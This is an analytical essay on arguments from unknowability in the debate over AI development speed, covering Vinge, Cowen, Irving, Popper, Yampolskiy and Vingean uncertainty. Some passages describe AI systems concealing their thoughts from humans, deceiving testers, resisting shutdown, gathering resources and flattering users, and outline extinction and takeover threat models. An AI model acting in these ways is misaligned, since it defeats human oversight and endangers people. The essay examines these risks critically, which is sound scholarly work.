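# Appeals to unknowability in arguments about the speed of technological progress

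## What an appeal to unknowability is

An appeal to unknowability is an argument that draws a conclusion about what to do from the premise that nobody can predict some future development. Such arguments are common in the dispute over how fast companies should develop artificial intelligence (AI). The economist Tyler Cowen argued in a 2023 essay that nobody can foresee where advanced AI will lead and that society should go ahead with it. Other writers start from the same premise and conclude that development should slow down.

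If one premise can lead to opposite conclusions, those conclusions must also depend on something else. Suppose two hikers in thick fog agree that they cannot see the path ahead. One wants to keep walking because the path has been fine all morning, and the other wants to stop because there are cliffs in the area. They disagree about the terrain, so an argument that mentions only the fog leaves out what they should be discussing.

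### Three grades of not knowing

People use "unknowable" for situations that have little in common. A patient waiting for a blood test result does not know it yet, but the answer exists, a standard procedure will reveal it, and the patient can find out roughly when it will arrive.

In practice, nobody can know today whether it will rain in Leeds on a particular afternoon next summer. Meteorologists understand the physics well enough, but small errors in today's measurements grow until a forecast that far ahead is useless, and nobody knows how to build instruments accurate enough to prevent this.

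Many smoke detectors contain a speck of americium, a radioactive metal. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, it is unknowable in principle which atom will decay next, because no measurement, however precise, could reveal it.

What people can know changes as they invent new methods. For most of history, parents could not learn a child's sex before birth, but ultrasound made this routine. Calling something unknowable in principle is therefore a very strong claim, because it covers every method anyone will ever invent, whereas saying "we don't know yet" claims almost nothing about the future.

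The grade of unknowability also depends on the question. Physicists can't predict which americium atom will decay next, but they know that half of them will have decayed in a little over four centuries. Anyone can say that next July in Leeds will be warmer than January, even though nobody can promise a dry afternoon. Because some questions about a subject can be answered when closely related ones can't, the claim that "the future of AI is unknowable" is hard to assess until the speaker names the question.

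### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Being unable to predict an outcome is different from being unable to put odds on it. A roulette player cannot predict where the ball will land, but the casino knows the odds exactly. Economists call it risk when the odds are known. When nobody can give a well-founded probability, they call it Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921. The founder of a firm that sells something no firm has sold before faces Knightian uncertainty because she has no earlier cases on which to base the probabilities in her business plan.

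The timing of the next radioactive decay in a smoke detector is unknowable in principle, yet it is a textbook case of risk because physicists can state the odds to several decimal places. "Nobody can predict it" therefore does not entail "nobody can say how likely it is", and an argument that moves from the first claim to the second needs a further reason.

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Suppose a coastal town is deciding whether to build a sea wall that should last eighty years. Its engineers use rival models of the ice sheets, and would disagree about the chance of a great flood even if they shared a model. The residents disagree about what the old harbour is worth. Each person may be quite confident, but the town still faces deep uncertainty because there are no agreed numbers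 to put into a calculation. The dispute over AI looks similar, since the parties disagree about how the technology will develop, the chance of disaster, and how much it matters to have the benefits ten years sooner.

### What governing the speed of AI can mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Superintelligence means an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Appeals to unknowability differ between the two. Engineers can run a frontier system, probe it and count its failures, so they can still learn much of what they do not know about it. No developer has shown that a superintelligent system exists, so ignorance about superintelligence may be harder to resolve.

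"Slowing AI down" is equally vague, since it can refer to testing rules, licensing, pacing or a pause. Testing rules require a developer to run certain tests before releasing a system or training it further, which delays the developer for as long as the tests take, and longer if the results are bad. Licensing requires the developer to get permission first, so the delay depends on how readily the regulator grants it. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them. For instance, a government might cap the yearly growth in the computing power used for the largest training runs. A pause stops some class of work, either for a fixed term or until developers meet a condition.

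Tests produce information, but a pause helps only if somebody uses the time to learn or prepare. A person could consistently support compulsory testing because nobody knows what the next system will do, and still oppose a pause.

### Vinge's wall across the future

The best-known source of the AI version is Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), who, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, was a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write science fiction full-time. He came to the idea partly through a problem in writing fiction. In his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he predicted that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then pass "far beyond our understanding". He thought some novelists already felt the effect, because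 a writer who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Ten years later, Vinge (1993) developed the complaint into an argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored. He named four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. Whichever came first, he expected the better minds to speed up progress, including the creation of still better minds in even less time. He took this idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who had called the process an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s.

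Vinge used an analogy with evolution to argue how large the break would be. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works, because every trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would, he argued, make the future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Existing models of how the world develops would then be useless, and he called the point at which people must discard them the Singularity. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite. As evidence that the effect had already begun, he said that science-fiction writers like himself kept running into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate carefully.

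This argument contains two claims, which Vinge's own terms separate. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs much faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a different kind of mind. To illustrate the second, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. Speed alone would bring the future sooner and leave people less time to prepare, but it would not put that future beyond human understanding, because human-like minds would be producing it. Only a difference in kind supports the conclusion that people could not understand the future. Vinge offered little support for such a difference except comparisons with animals, and he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like.

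The same essay forecasts in its abstract that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end "shortly after". Vinge based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been promising such things for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also said he could be wrong if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. In that case, the hardware of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion, and the Singularity might never come. In notes from 2003, included in a later reprint of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he still thought the range reasonable. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the wider range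 runs until 2030.

It is less odd than it first seems to date an event to within twenty-five years and call everything after it unknowable. The date depends on chips and human engineers, which the old models still cover, but what comes afterwards depends on the decisions of minds that do not exist yet.

But Vinge did not keep to that division. In the 1993 essay he also described the far side of the wall. He wrote that progress there would be very rapid, that human extinction was possible, that no physical confinement would hold the new minds, and that their ability to merge and copy parts of themselves would strain human ideas of the self. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of his later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (Vinge, 2007), he called a Singularity within a few decades the most likely outcome and its other side unknowable. Yet he then predicted how superintelligent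 machines would behave. He doubted that they would exterminate humanity, because he thought they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup.

His critics noticed this early. According to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea in 1998. Thirteen did, and two weeks of open discussion by email followed. Vinge replied that the most frequent objection was to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He restated it as the claim that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past, and called this mild form very credible. He wrote that his intuition still favoured the strong form, but that he had no "killer argument" for it, and that over the previous five or ten years a more level-headed view of superhuman minds had come to seem more and more plausible to him. In *Singularity*,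 a post to the email list, Hanson (1998) took this as more or less a withdrawal. He concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though for some reason Vinge still liked the word.

Hal Finney also criticized the animal comparison, in a post included in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), a selection of the emails. He asked what insects get wrong about people. A butterfly understands nothing of human society, but it avoids large animals, and since some humans try to catch butterflies, its crude model of them works. Fleas and cockroaches have benefited greatly from humanity. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some simple things about far superior minds without following their thoughts, an idea close to what later writers call Vingean uncertainty. His reply shows that "they would be to us as we are to insects" does not imply "we could predict nothing". It does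 not show that people could predict the things they most care about, such as whether they would survive, since the butterfly's model does not help it against a new pesticide.

Vinge never fully abandoned the strong version. In a 2008 interview published in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he was closer than most people to the view that nobody can see past the event, and that a goldfish could not understand the conversation he was having.

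Vinge's views on what should be done about this are less well known. In his 1993 essay, he held that stopping was impossible because, even if every government feared the Singularity, the economic and military advantage of each advance was so great that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He did not argue that ignorance of the outcome was a reason to go ahead or to stop. His argument was about competition, and it would be just as strong if everyone could foresee the future. He did think humans could steer to some extent, since they would set the initial conditions, but he conceded that it might not be clear which nudge was the right one. Here unknowability does affect policy, because steering requires some idea of where each course leads.

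By 2003 Vinge thought the answer might depend on the pace of the change. A "hard takeoff", in which control passes to superhuman minds within a few hundred hours, would be very hard to plan for. A "soft takeoff" over decades seemed much more open to planning and experiment. Although Vinge gave the debate its picture of an opaque wall, in September 1998 he had even ranked the scenarios by likelihood, while calling it foolish to bet. In the list, which Finney and colleagues preserve, a very hard takeoff came first. Second was no Singularity at all, because programmers never master complexity.

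### The questions to ask

Anyone judging an appeal to unknowability first has to find out what the claim is. Vinge's critics needed several rounds of correspondence to find out what he was claiming. The questions below are in order, since each depends on the answers before it. For example, if the thing said to be unknowable turns out to be predictable, the argument's premise is false and there is no need to ask what it implies.

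1. **What exactly does the speaker call unknowable?** It could be the date of a development, its details, the general kind of outcome, or the chance that it ends in catastrophe. A good case for one of these is often a poor case for the others.
2. **Is it?** The speaker may mean not known yet, not knowable in practice or not knowable in principle, and each needs its own evidence. Claims about principle call for an argument that covers all possible methods. Claims about practice call for a look at how forecasters have done.
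3. **What follows about probability?** Some people hear "nobody knows" and treat the danger as negligible, others treat it as an even chance, and others refuse to give a number. None of these follows from ignorance alone.
4. **What follows about policy?** Here the speaker needs further premises: how bad the worst case is, whether anyone could undo the damage, what delay costs, and which side has to prove its case.
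5. **Would waiting help?** Waiting makes sense if the missing knowledge will arrive, if it will arrive before the decision that cannot be taken back, and if somebody will be in a position to act on it. A patient waiting for a blood test can usually count on all of this. Vinge's hard takeoff would leave people a few hundred hours.

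## Writing the argument out in full

Most appeals to unknowability are a sentence or two long and leave out some of their premises. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave a typical one on the BBC programme *Newsnight* in 2026. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said that people had never created beings that might soon be smarter than themselves, that "We don't know what's going to happen", and that "We should obviously be cautious". Listeners fill in the gaps without noticing. Written out, the argument runs:

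1. People may soon create beings smarter than themselves, which nobody has done before.
2. Nobody knows what will happen then.
3. (Unstated) The possible outcomes include a catastrophe, and its chance is too large to ignore.
4. (Unstated) Caution would lower that chance at a price worth paying.
5. Therefore people should be cautious.

Hinton gave some support for the claim about catastrophe in the same interview. He said that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, although he added that nobody knows how to estimate the probability. The claim that the benefits of caution outweigh its drawbacks is harder to assess, because "caution" could mean anything from a larger research budget to a ban.

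Writing the argument out in full shows an opponent which premise to reject. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that when other philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, it is usually unclear whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it isn't. The post then puts its own case into numbered premises. Although the case is an argument from uncertainty, its first premise is a confident prediction that superintelligence is only a matter of time, because nothing in principle prevents it and nobody should count on politics to prevent it.

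Anyone who reconstructs another person's argument has to add premises and can easily add foolish ones. A fair reconstruction uses the weakest premise from which the conclusion follows. Hinton, for example, does not need to claim that catastrophe is likely.

### What the speaker calls unknowable

"The future of AI" can mean at least five things, one of which is the speed of progress. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, discussed that speed in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*. He thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years but could take ten.

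People may also mean the abilities that appear along the way. AI models do best at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematical proof. The main uncertainty in Irving's dates is whether models will become as good at "fuzzy" tasks, which call for intuition and loose planning.

Vinge's wall was a limit on predicting what a smarter system would do. Someone could be certain that a machine will plan better than any human and still have no idea what it will plan.

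The effects on society are a separate matter, because they depend on what millions of people do with a technology. Even though a printer in the 1450s knew what his press could do, he could not have known how cheap books would affect the Church.

The effects of regulation are easy to forget. Readers of the newsletter AI Snake Oil raised them in comments on an article arguing that nobody knows how large the risk from AI is. One pointed out that policymakers need an estimate of what their intervention would cause. Another objected that the article had ignored the downsides of restricting AI, which might be enormous.

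The history of printing is good evidence that people are bad at foreseeing social effects, but it is little help in predicting how a superintelligent system would act, because a printing press has no plans of its own.

### What the speaker concludes

The usual conclusions are to go ahead, to wait for evidence, to slow down, or to prepare for many futures. "Wait for evidence" is the least clear of these. Companies keep building in the meantime, so waiting differs from going ahead only if the speaker says what evidence would be enough. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interview with the AI safety researcher David Krueger, the interviewer grants that a doomsday scenario is possible but has yet to see anyone show how it would happen. Since basic freedoms are at stake, the interviewer puts the burden of proof on those who want to intervene. The burden of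 proof determines which side loses if neither can establish its case. Irving puts it on the developers instead, since he thinks they have no strong argument that their safety methods will keep working.

Preparing for many futures commits a person to less. Irving told 80,000 Hours that his new research organisation, Resolution, works across six fields, from complexity theory to philosophy, because neither he nor the AI companies know what will work. He also thinks any government can build defences against biological and computer attacks without waiting for others. Someone who opposes a pause could agree with him on both points.

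The mathematician Timothy Gowers draws a similar conclusion in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where he explains why he joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which his colleague Jacob Tsimerman was setting up. He was less worried than Tsimerman but did not really know how worried he ought to be. Because the stakes were so high, he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question.

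Besides ignorance and high stakes, even "study it" requires the premise that study can change the outcome. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. This assumes that they can cut it at all, but that is a modest assumption compared with what a pause requires, since a few mathematicians changing fields is a very small loss to the rest of the world.

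### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

Tyler Cowen's essay of March 2023, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), appeared on the blog Marginal Revolution. He begins with the claim that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble. Their country dominated much of the world and kept them fairly safe, and no truly radical technological change occurred. He expects AI to end the technological calm, and thinks American dominance may end soon too, depending on events in Ukraine and Taiwan. In numbered form, his argument is roughly this:

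1. Nobody can predict the medium-term or long-term results of a radical new technology, although people can predict the short term imperfectly.
2. So every specific scenario for advanced AI, including human extinction, is unlikely.
3. The long calm is ending anyway, so staying put is not an option.
4. If America waits, China may take the lead, and no international agreement is available.
5. More freely available intelligence could bring immense benefits, including help against other threats to human survival.
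6. A civilization that turns away from more intelligence may lack the confidence to survive.
7. Therefore America should "take the plunge".

He adds that he supports alignment work and has funded some of it, as he would support efforts to improve any technology. So he concludes that development should go ahead while people try to make the systems safer.

The opening two claims make up what Cowen calls "radical agnosticism". Scott Alexander's reply on his blog Astral Codex Ten attacks the inference from uncertainty to safety. If that inference were sound, it would remove one reason for stopping, but Cowen would still need a reason to go ahead. He seems to see this, because he imagines a reader asking whether anyone would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He answers that the old stability is ending and people will face radical uncertainty whatever they do.

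That answer depends on why the period without radical change is ending. Cowen himself says it is ending because of AI. If so, he has assumed that AI will go ahead, which is the point in dispute. His other reasons are biomedicine, which he says "might" also be transformative, and the threat to American dominance, about which he says we don't know. Neither shows that a world without rapid AI progress would be as uncertain as a world with it.

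Cowen could repair the argument by appealing to rivals. If Chinese companies will build advanced AI whatever Americans do, then America can't preserve the calm by holding back. The argument then depends almost entirely on the claim that no agreement is possible. His evidence is that countries could not revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine. Those are reasonable grounds for pessimism about treaties, but they concern diplomacy over the next few years, which has little to do with the mystery of superintelligence.

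The benefits are a reason to have the technology at some point, but they don't show how soon. Pacing would postpone them, and the delay could harm, say, a patient who needs a cure next year, but society would not lose the benefits forever. To conclude from large benefits that development should go at full speed, Cowen needs either a claim about the harm of delay or his claim about China.

Cowen's conclusion depends little on ignorance of the odds, as two hypothetical cases show. If researchers learned that advanced AI carried exactly a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction, his claims about rivals and benefits would support going ahead about as well as before. But he would lose much of his case if the odds were completely unknown and every major government had signed an enforceable treaty.

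At least one sympathetic reader took the essay this way. Cowen republished it in The Free Press, an online newspaper, and the editor's introduction summarizes his argument as the claim that this technology "cannot and will not be stopped". That claim is about inevitability, and someone could believe it even if they knew exactly where AI will lead.

Cowen also argues that intelligent people become pessimistic because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society might hold together, so the longer they reason about a wide-open future, the gloomier they get. If he is right, pessimists should trust their conviction less. But this bias could exist even if the future were fairly predictable, and it does not show which step in a particular pessimist's argument is wrong.

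### Irving's case for a pause

Irving's *TIME* essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) starts from a similar admission of ignorance. Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the AI Security Institute. The first four premises below come from the essay, and the next three come from his interview with 80,000 Hours.

1. The most basic disputes about AI's future and safety are open, and they will probably stay open until it is too late to change course.
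2. What people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome.
3. A superintelligent system could kill everyone, using skills close to those that companies already train for.
4. The chance that AI kills everyone is about 50%.
5. Nobody has strong evidence that present safety methods will keep working once systems pass human level.
6. A slowdown would give developers time to use safer methods that may be too slow or too expensive in a race.
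7. It would cost relatively little, because existing models would continue to produce economic growth.
8. Therefore the time to pause AI development is now.

The news summary *Media Monitor* (2026) lists the skills he has in mind: hacking, persuading people to act for the system, concealing its thoughts from humans, and planning and coordination between AI agents. He says concealment is increasingly common in the most capable models.

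Irving writes that he does not mean the 50% figure to be precise. *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, published by the Ukrainian news site Glavred, reports that he settled on a range of 10% to 90% several years ago because he did not trust himself to be more exact. He later decided that the honest thing to do was give the middle. He does not expect his estimate to leave that range until humanity has either survived or died out.

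The bottom of Irving's range matters much more to the case for a pause than the middle. If he had said 10%, most readers who accepted his other premises would still want a pause, because a 10% chance of everyone dying is enormous. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) describes a study in which 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of the century at 0.38%. Someone who accepts that number has rejected Irving's lower limit. Repeating that the future is uncertain will not change their mind, so Irving needs reasons for thinking the danger is at least 10%.

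His reasons concern training. He told 80,000 Hours that around 2022 he and his colleagues at DeepMind had a model that was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when it answered factual questions. When they then trained it to write poetry, it readily produced racist verse. The good behaviour had not carried over to the new task. He also points out that a program that learns the board game Go by playing only a weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. By the same logic, a system that learns by satisfying human judges weaker than itself could become good at satisfying them and bad at the real task.

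These examples show that good behaviour sometimes fails to carry over, but not how often it would fail in a superintelligent system or whether a failure would kill anyone. Irving agrees that the companies' plans could work, but he denies that anyone has a strong argument that they will.

Ignorance matters more in Irving's argument than in Cowen's, because Irving makes a claim about when it will end. If researchers could settle the basic disputes next year and superintelligence were five years away, governments could reasonably wait a year before deciding on a pause. Irving says "now" because he expects the answers to come too late.

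But if the disputes will stay open until it is too late, as the premise says, it is unclear how anyone would know when to end the pause. He could mean that they will stay open at the present speed, in which case extra time might settle them. He could also say that a pause would lower the risk even if it didn't settle the disputes. In the interview, he suggests that an alignment method might work but run two to ten times slower than its rivals. A company in a race could not accept that delay, but a temporary pause might make the method usable. He does not expect a pause to stop progress altogether, and he thinks superintelligence might arrive before long even with one.

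His claim about what would be lost by stopping is weaker. He believes that people have barely learned to use the models they already have, and would keep finding valuable uses for them for ten years if all new training stopped. When the interviewer, Tom Reed, asked what evidence supported this, if growth statistics did not, Irving pointed to the heavy use of coding systems and to his own experience. He acknowledges that stronger models would do more things better, and probably more cheaply, but he would give that up to have more time for safety.

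### The consistency test

An author who says that nobody can predict something should not rely on a prediction of it. A reader can check this by listing the forecasts that the conclusion needs, crossing out any that the author's own claim of unknowability rules out, and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, the conclusion may still be true, but the author must either find other support for it or claim less ignorance.

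Cowen's forecasts about China and international agreements are consistent with his argument, since he allows short-term prediction. But he also expects the good from the coming technological upheaval to "considerably outweigh the bad", even though he says no one is good at predicting the longer-term results of a radical technology.

Cowen might reply that he is making only a pattern prediction, which gives the general kind of outcome without its details or date. Fire and the printing press did harm but were good on the whole, so he expects the same of AI. This position is coherent, but "No one can foresee those futures!" can then mean only that nobody can foresee the details. His opponents can make pattern predictions too, for instance that humans would lose control to much smarter systems. Cowen may have good reasons to reject that prediction, but to give them he would have to argue about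 how AI works, which he advises his readers not to get drawn into.

Cowen's concession that people can predict the short term is also awkward, because he does not say where the short term ends. If superintelligence is two or three years away, as Irving told 80,000 Hours he expects, some of the danger may fall within the short term.

AI companies hope that the good behaviour of present models will carry over to superhuman ones. Irving objects that this is extrapolation, because none of their data come from superhuman systems. His own data do not either, and the poetry model and the Go programs are at least as far from superintelligence as anything the companies have studied.

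Irving has a partial defence. A company that says its methods will work needs them to work in the new conditions, whereas he needs only a few failures to show that nobody should take success for granted. That justifies saying the methods could fail, but not a figure of 50%, or even 10%. For those numbers he has to rely on judgement, much as the people he criticizes do.

Irving also thinks aligned superintelligent systems would solve ageing and make it possible to upload human minds into machines, perhaps within a couple of years. Cowen would surely call this unforeseeable, but the case for a pause doesn't depend on it. Nor does the case depend on Irving's expected date. An early arrival has to be a serious possibility for his argument to work, but it doesn't have to be the most likely outcome.

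He cannot give up the forecast that the basic disputes will stay open too long. This is a prediction about what researchers will learn over several years, and his own organisation exists to help them learn faster. He can consistently hope that Resolution succeeds while advising governments not to count on it. But he has to support his pessimism with evidence about research, because the questions being open today doesn't show how long they will stay open.

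The test also reveals inconsistencies in arguments that recommend no particular policy. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom The Irish Times interviewed, writes that predictions about AI catastrophe vary so much "because we are clueless", and that they therefore tell us little about the world. Yet she thinks the superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth. She could reasonably defend this by pointing to their good records on other questions, but that would mean people are not entirely clueless.

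Without the appeals to ignorance, Cowen and Irving still disagree about whether the leading developers could slow down together. In 2023 Cowen thought no form of international cooperation was possible. Irving thinks agreement among fewer than ten people, including the heads of AI companies and the leaders of a couple of countries, might be enough, though he is unsure whether the political will exists. If Cowen is right, an American pause might mainly change which country builds the dangerous system, and a 50% chance of extinction would be a poor reason for America to pause alone. If Irving is right, staying put for a few years is an option after all, and Cowen needs a different answer to the question about the plane.

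## Testing claims that prediction is impossible in principle

Cowen and Irving both say that people cannot foresee where AI leads, but neither tries to prove that foresight is impossible. Other writers have offered such proofs, or arguments close to them. If one of these applied to the question, there would be no point in checking how well forecasters have done.

An impossibility proof rules out only what it states. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts. Greek geometers had already done it with a marked ruler, and a carpenter with a protractor can get as close as the job requires. Testing a claim that prediction is impossible therefore involves checking which tools the proof excludes and how much precision it requires.

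### Popper and Deutsch on future knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher Karl Popper attacked the idea that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to foretell what comes next. He called this idea historicism, and Marxism was one of his main targets. As the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts, Popper had his main arguments by 1935 but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface of 1957 he claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The core of the refutation is short:

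1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people would deny the first premise. Popper defended the second by arguing that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can work out today a result it will only reach tomorrow. For example, a mathematician who could write down in January the proof she will find in June would already have found it in January.

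This argument is convincing about the content of a discovery that nobody has made. It does not apply to a teacher, who can predict which theorem her pupils will work out next week because she already knows it. It also does not show that people cannot predict how fast discoveries will come. When American agencies launched the Human Genome Project in 1990, they did not know most of the three billion letters in human DNA, but they planned to have the sequence within fifteen years. Researchers announced in 2003 that they had essentially finished. The forecast worked because scientists already had a method and mainly needed to make it faster and cheaper. Nobody had a comparable method for curing Alzheimer's disease. The planners could not have worked out by logic alone which of the two goals they could schedule.

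People can also predict limits. Whatever doctors discover, the number of people who turn fifty in 2060 cannot exceed the number born in 2010. Physicists don't expect any inventor to build a machine that puts out more energy than it takes in. Popper did not object to such predictions, because he thought scientific laws rule out certain events. He also thought social scientists could predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

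Because of that allowance, Popper's argument does not apply to Marx if he never made unconditional predictions and only pointed to tendencies that might not prevail. A writer for Mises Wire mentions this objection, then sets it aside. Many claims about AI are also conditional. One example is the claim that rewarding a model for pleasing its users will make it flatter them. Researchers can test this without knowing what anyone will discover in the 2030s.

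Popper's conclusion is also a little broader than his premises support. Knowledge can strongly influence history without determining all of it, so his premises show only that people cannot predict history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. Popper accepted this restriction. AI is still hard to predict, because its future depends largely on what researchers discover, and a superintelligent system might make discoveries of its own. Readers therefore have good reason to distrust any detailed story about the 2040s, including optimistic ones.

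The physicist David Deutsch extended Popper's argument. According to a Times Higher Education review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which rests on present knowledge, from prophecy, which ignores knowledge that people do not have yet. He adds that nobody can give even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect. People in 1900, for example, had never thought of the internet, so they had no view of how likely it was. If Deutsch is right, Irving's 50% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally worthless, since human survival may depend on safety methods that nobody has discovered.

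Deutsch's example does not fully support his claim. Nobody can assign odds to an outcome they have never imagined, but people have been imagining an AI catastrophe for decades. Deutsch could answer that undiscovered knowledge still affects how likely the catastrophe is. That is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it does not make every probability baseless. A drug company starting human trials of a new compound can't know what it will learn, yet it knows that about nine in ten compounds at that stage never reach the market. Those compounds are a reference class, a set of past cases from which people estimate the probability of a new one. Deutsch's claim is therefore too strong in general. It is more plausible for the first superintelligent system, because nobody agrees on which past cases resemble it.

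### Yampolskiy's proof about smarter minds

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), tries to prove that people cannot "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a smarter system, even if they know its final goals. He argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
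3. So that person would be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
5. Therefore no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that anyone who can predict an agent's decisions must be as intelligent as the agent. A patient whose surgeon has explained an operation can predict what the surgeon will do, but could not have chosen the operation herself. In the same way, a person could predict what a superintelligence would do if it truthfully announced its plans. This would help little with a system that deceives people, but it shows that predicting a good decision can take less intelligence than finding one.

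A predictor could also use a copy of the system. Someone with a second copy of a chess program, for example, can often find out its next move by giving the copy the same position. Yampolskiy could reply that the predictor is now a person plus a program, and that this pair is as smart as the program. The proof would then hold, but only for people without such help. Developers have copies of their systems and learn a good deal by testing them. But a test never reproduces the real situation exactly, and a clever system might notice the difference.

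Vinge's "weak superhumanity" is only a faster human-like mind, so a team of people might reproduce each of its decisions given enough time. But taking a year to predict what the system decides in a second would be useless in practice.

Even with these exceptions, the proof supports the narrower claim that, in a complicated domain, an unaided person cannot always predict in time what a system that chooses better than they do will choose. This is close to true by definition, but it means that a company cannot make such a system safe by anticipating each of its choices.

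Yampolskiy allows that statistical analysis may predict better than chance, though he thinks its accuracy has a limit. His suggested rule of thumb is that the amount of surprise grows with the gap in intelligence, which makes unpredictability a matter of degree. He also cites others' predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought a superintelligence would spread into space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Bostrom also suggested that the world might settle into one of a fairly small number of states, depending on the values of the people who built the superintelligence. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics to exclude some futures.

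Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible forever, although people can still make AI safer. His proof does not establish this, because engineers can sometimes guarantee a limit on behaviour without predicting the behaviour. For example, nobody can foresee a strong chess program's moves, but simple code that checks each move against the rules can ensure that the program plays only legal ones.

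He also cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science. It shows that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program they have designed to be easy to check. Defining "harmless" may be far harder than defining "legal in chess", and enforcing it on a system smarter than its checker may be harder still. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will achieve perfect safety, but they are separate from the proof about predicting decisions.

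### Knowing the goal without knowing the moves

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes how an observer reasoning about a more capable system becomes less sure of what it will do but more sure of the outcome. For example, the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not predict its exact moves, because that would have required playing chess as well as it did, but they knew it would try to win.

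Arbital introduces a second opponent, RandomBlue, to separate uncertainty about moves from uncertainty about results. Before each move, a human player assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The player therefore has the same expectations about each opponent's next move, yet he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while the same move by Deep Blue is probably good for a reason the player missed.

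To predict the result, an observer needs to know the system's goal and whether the system is strong enough to achieve it. Deep Blue had the same goal in both of its matches against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it lost in 1996 and won in 1997. Similarly, the claim that a superintelligence would achieve any goal it had assumes that no obstacle would be too great for it, and that assumption needs support beyond the definition of superintelligence.

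Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the code. Today's developers train a model on examples and feedback, so they have less direct knowledge of the goal it ends up with. Irving's example of the model that wrote racist verse illustrates this.

Arbital argues that observers can make some predictions without knowing an agent's goal. Explorers who found a huge, well-designed alien machine could recognize superconducting cables as an efficient way to move electricity, even without knowing what the electricity was for. Many different goals call for the same means, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Some people who fear advanced AI use this idea to predict that a superintelligent system would gather resources and resist being switched off, whatever its ultimate goal.

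This prediction also applies only if the system pursues some goal across many situations and has ways of getting resources. Deep Blue never tried to acquire more computers, because its only choices were chess moves. Even if both conditions hold, the prediction leaves open whether the system's final goal includes human welfare.

Arbital also suggests inferring a system's goal from what its past actions achieved. This works only if the goal stays the same when the system's circumstances change. The dispute over Vingean uncertainty therefore becomes one about the effects of training, which researchers can study in existing systems, rather than about the limits of human understanding.

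### Computational irreducibility

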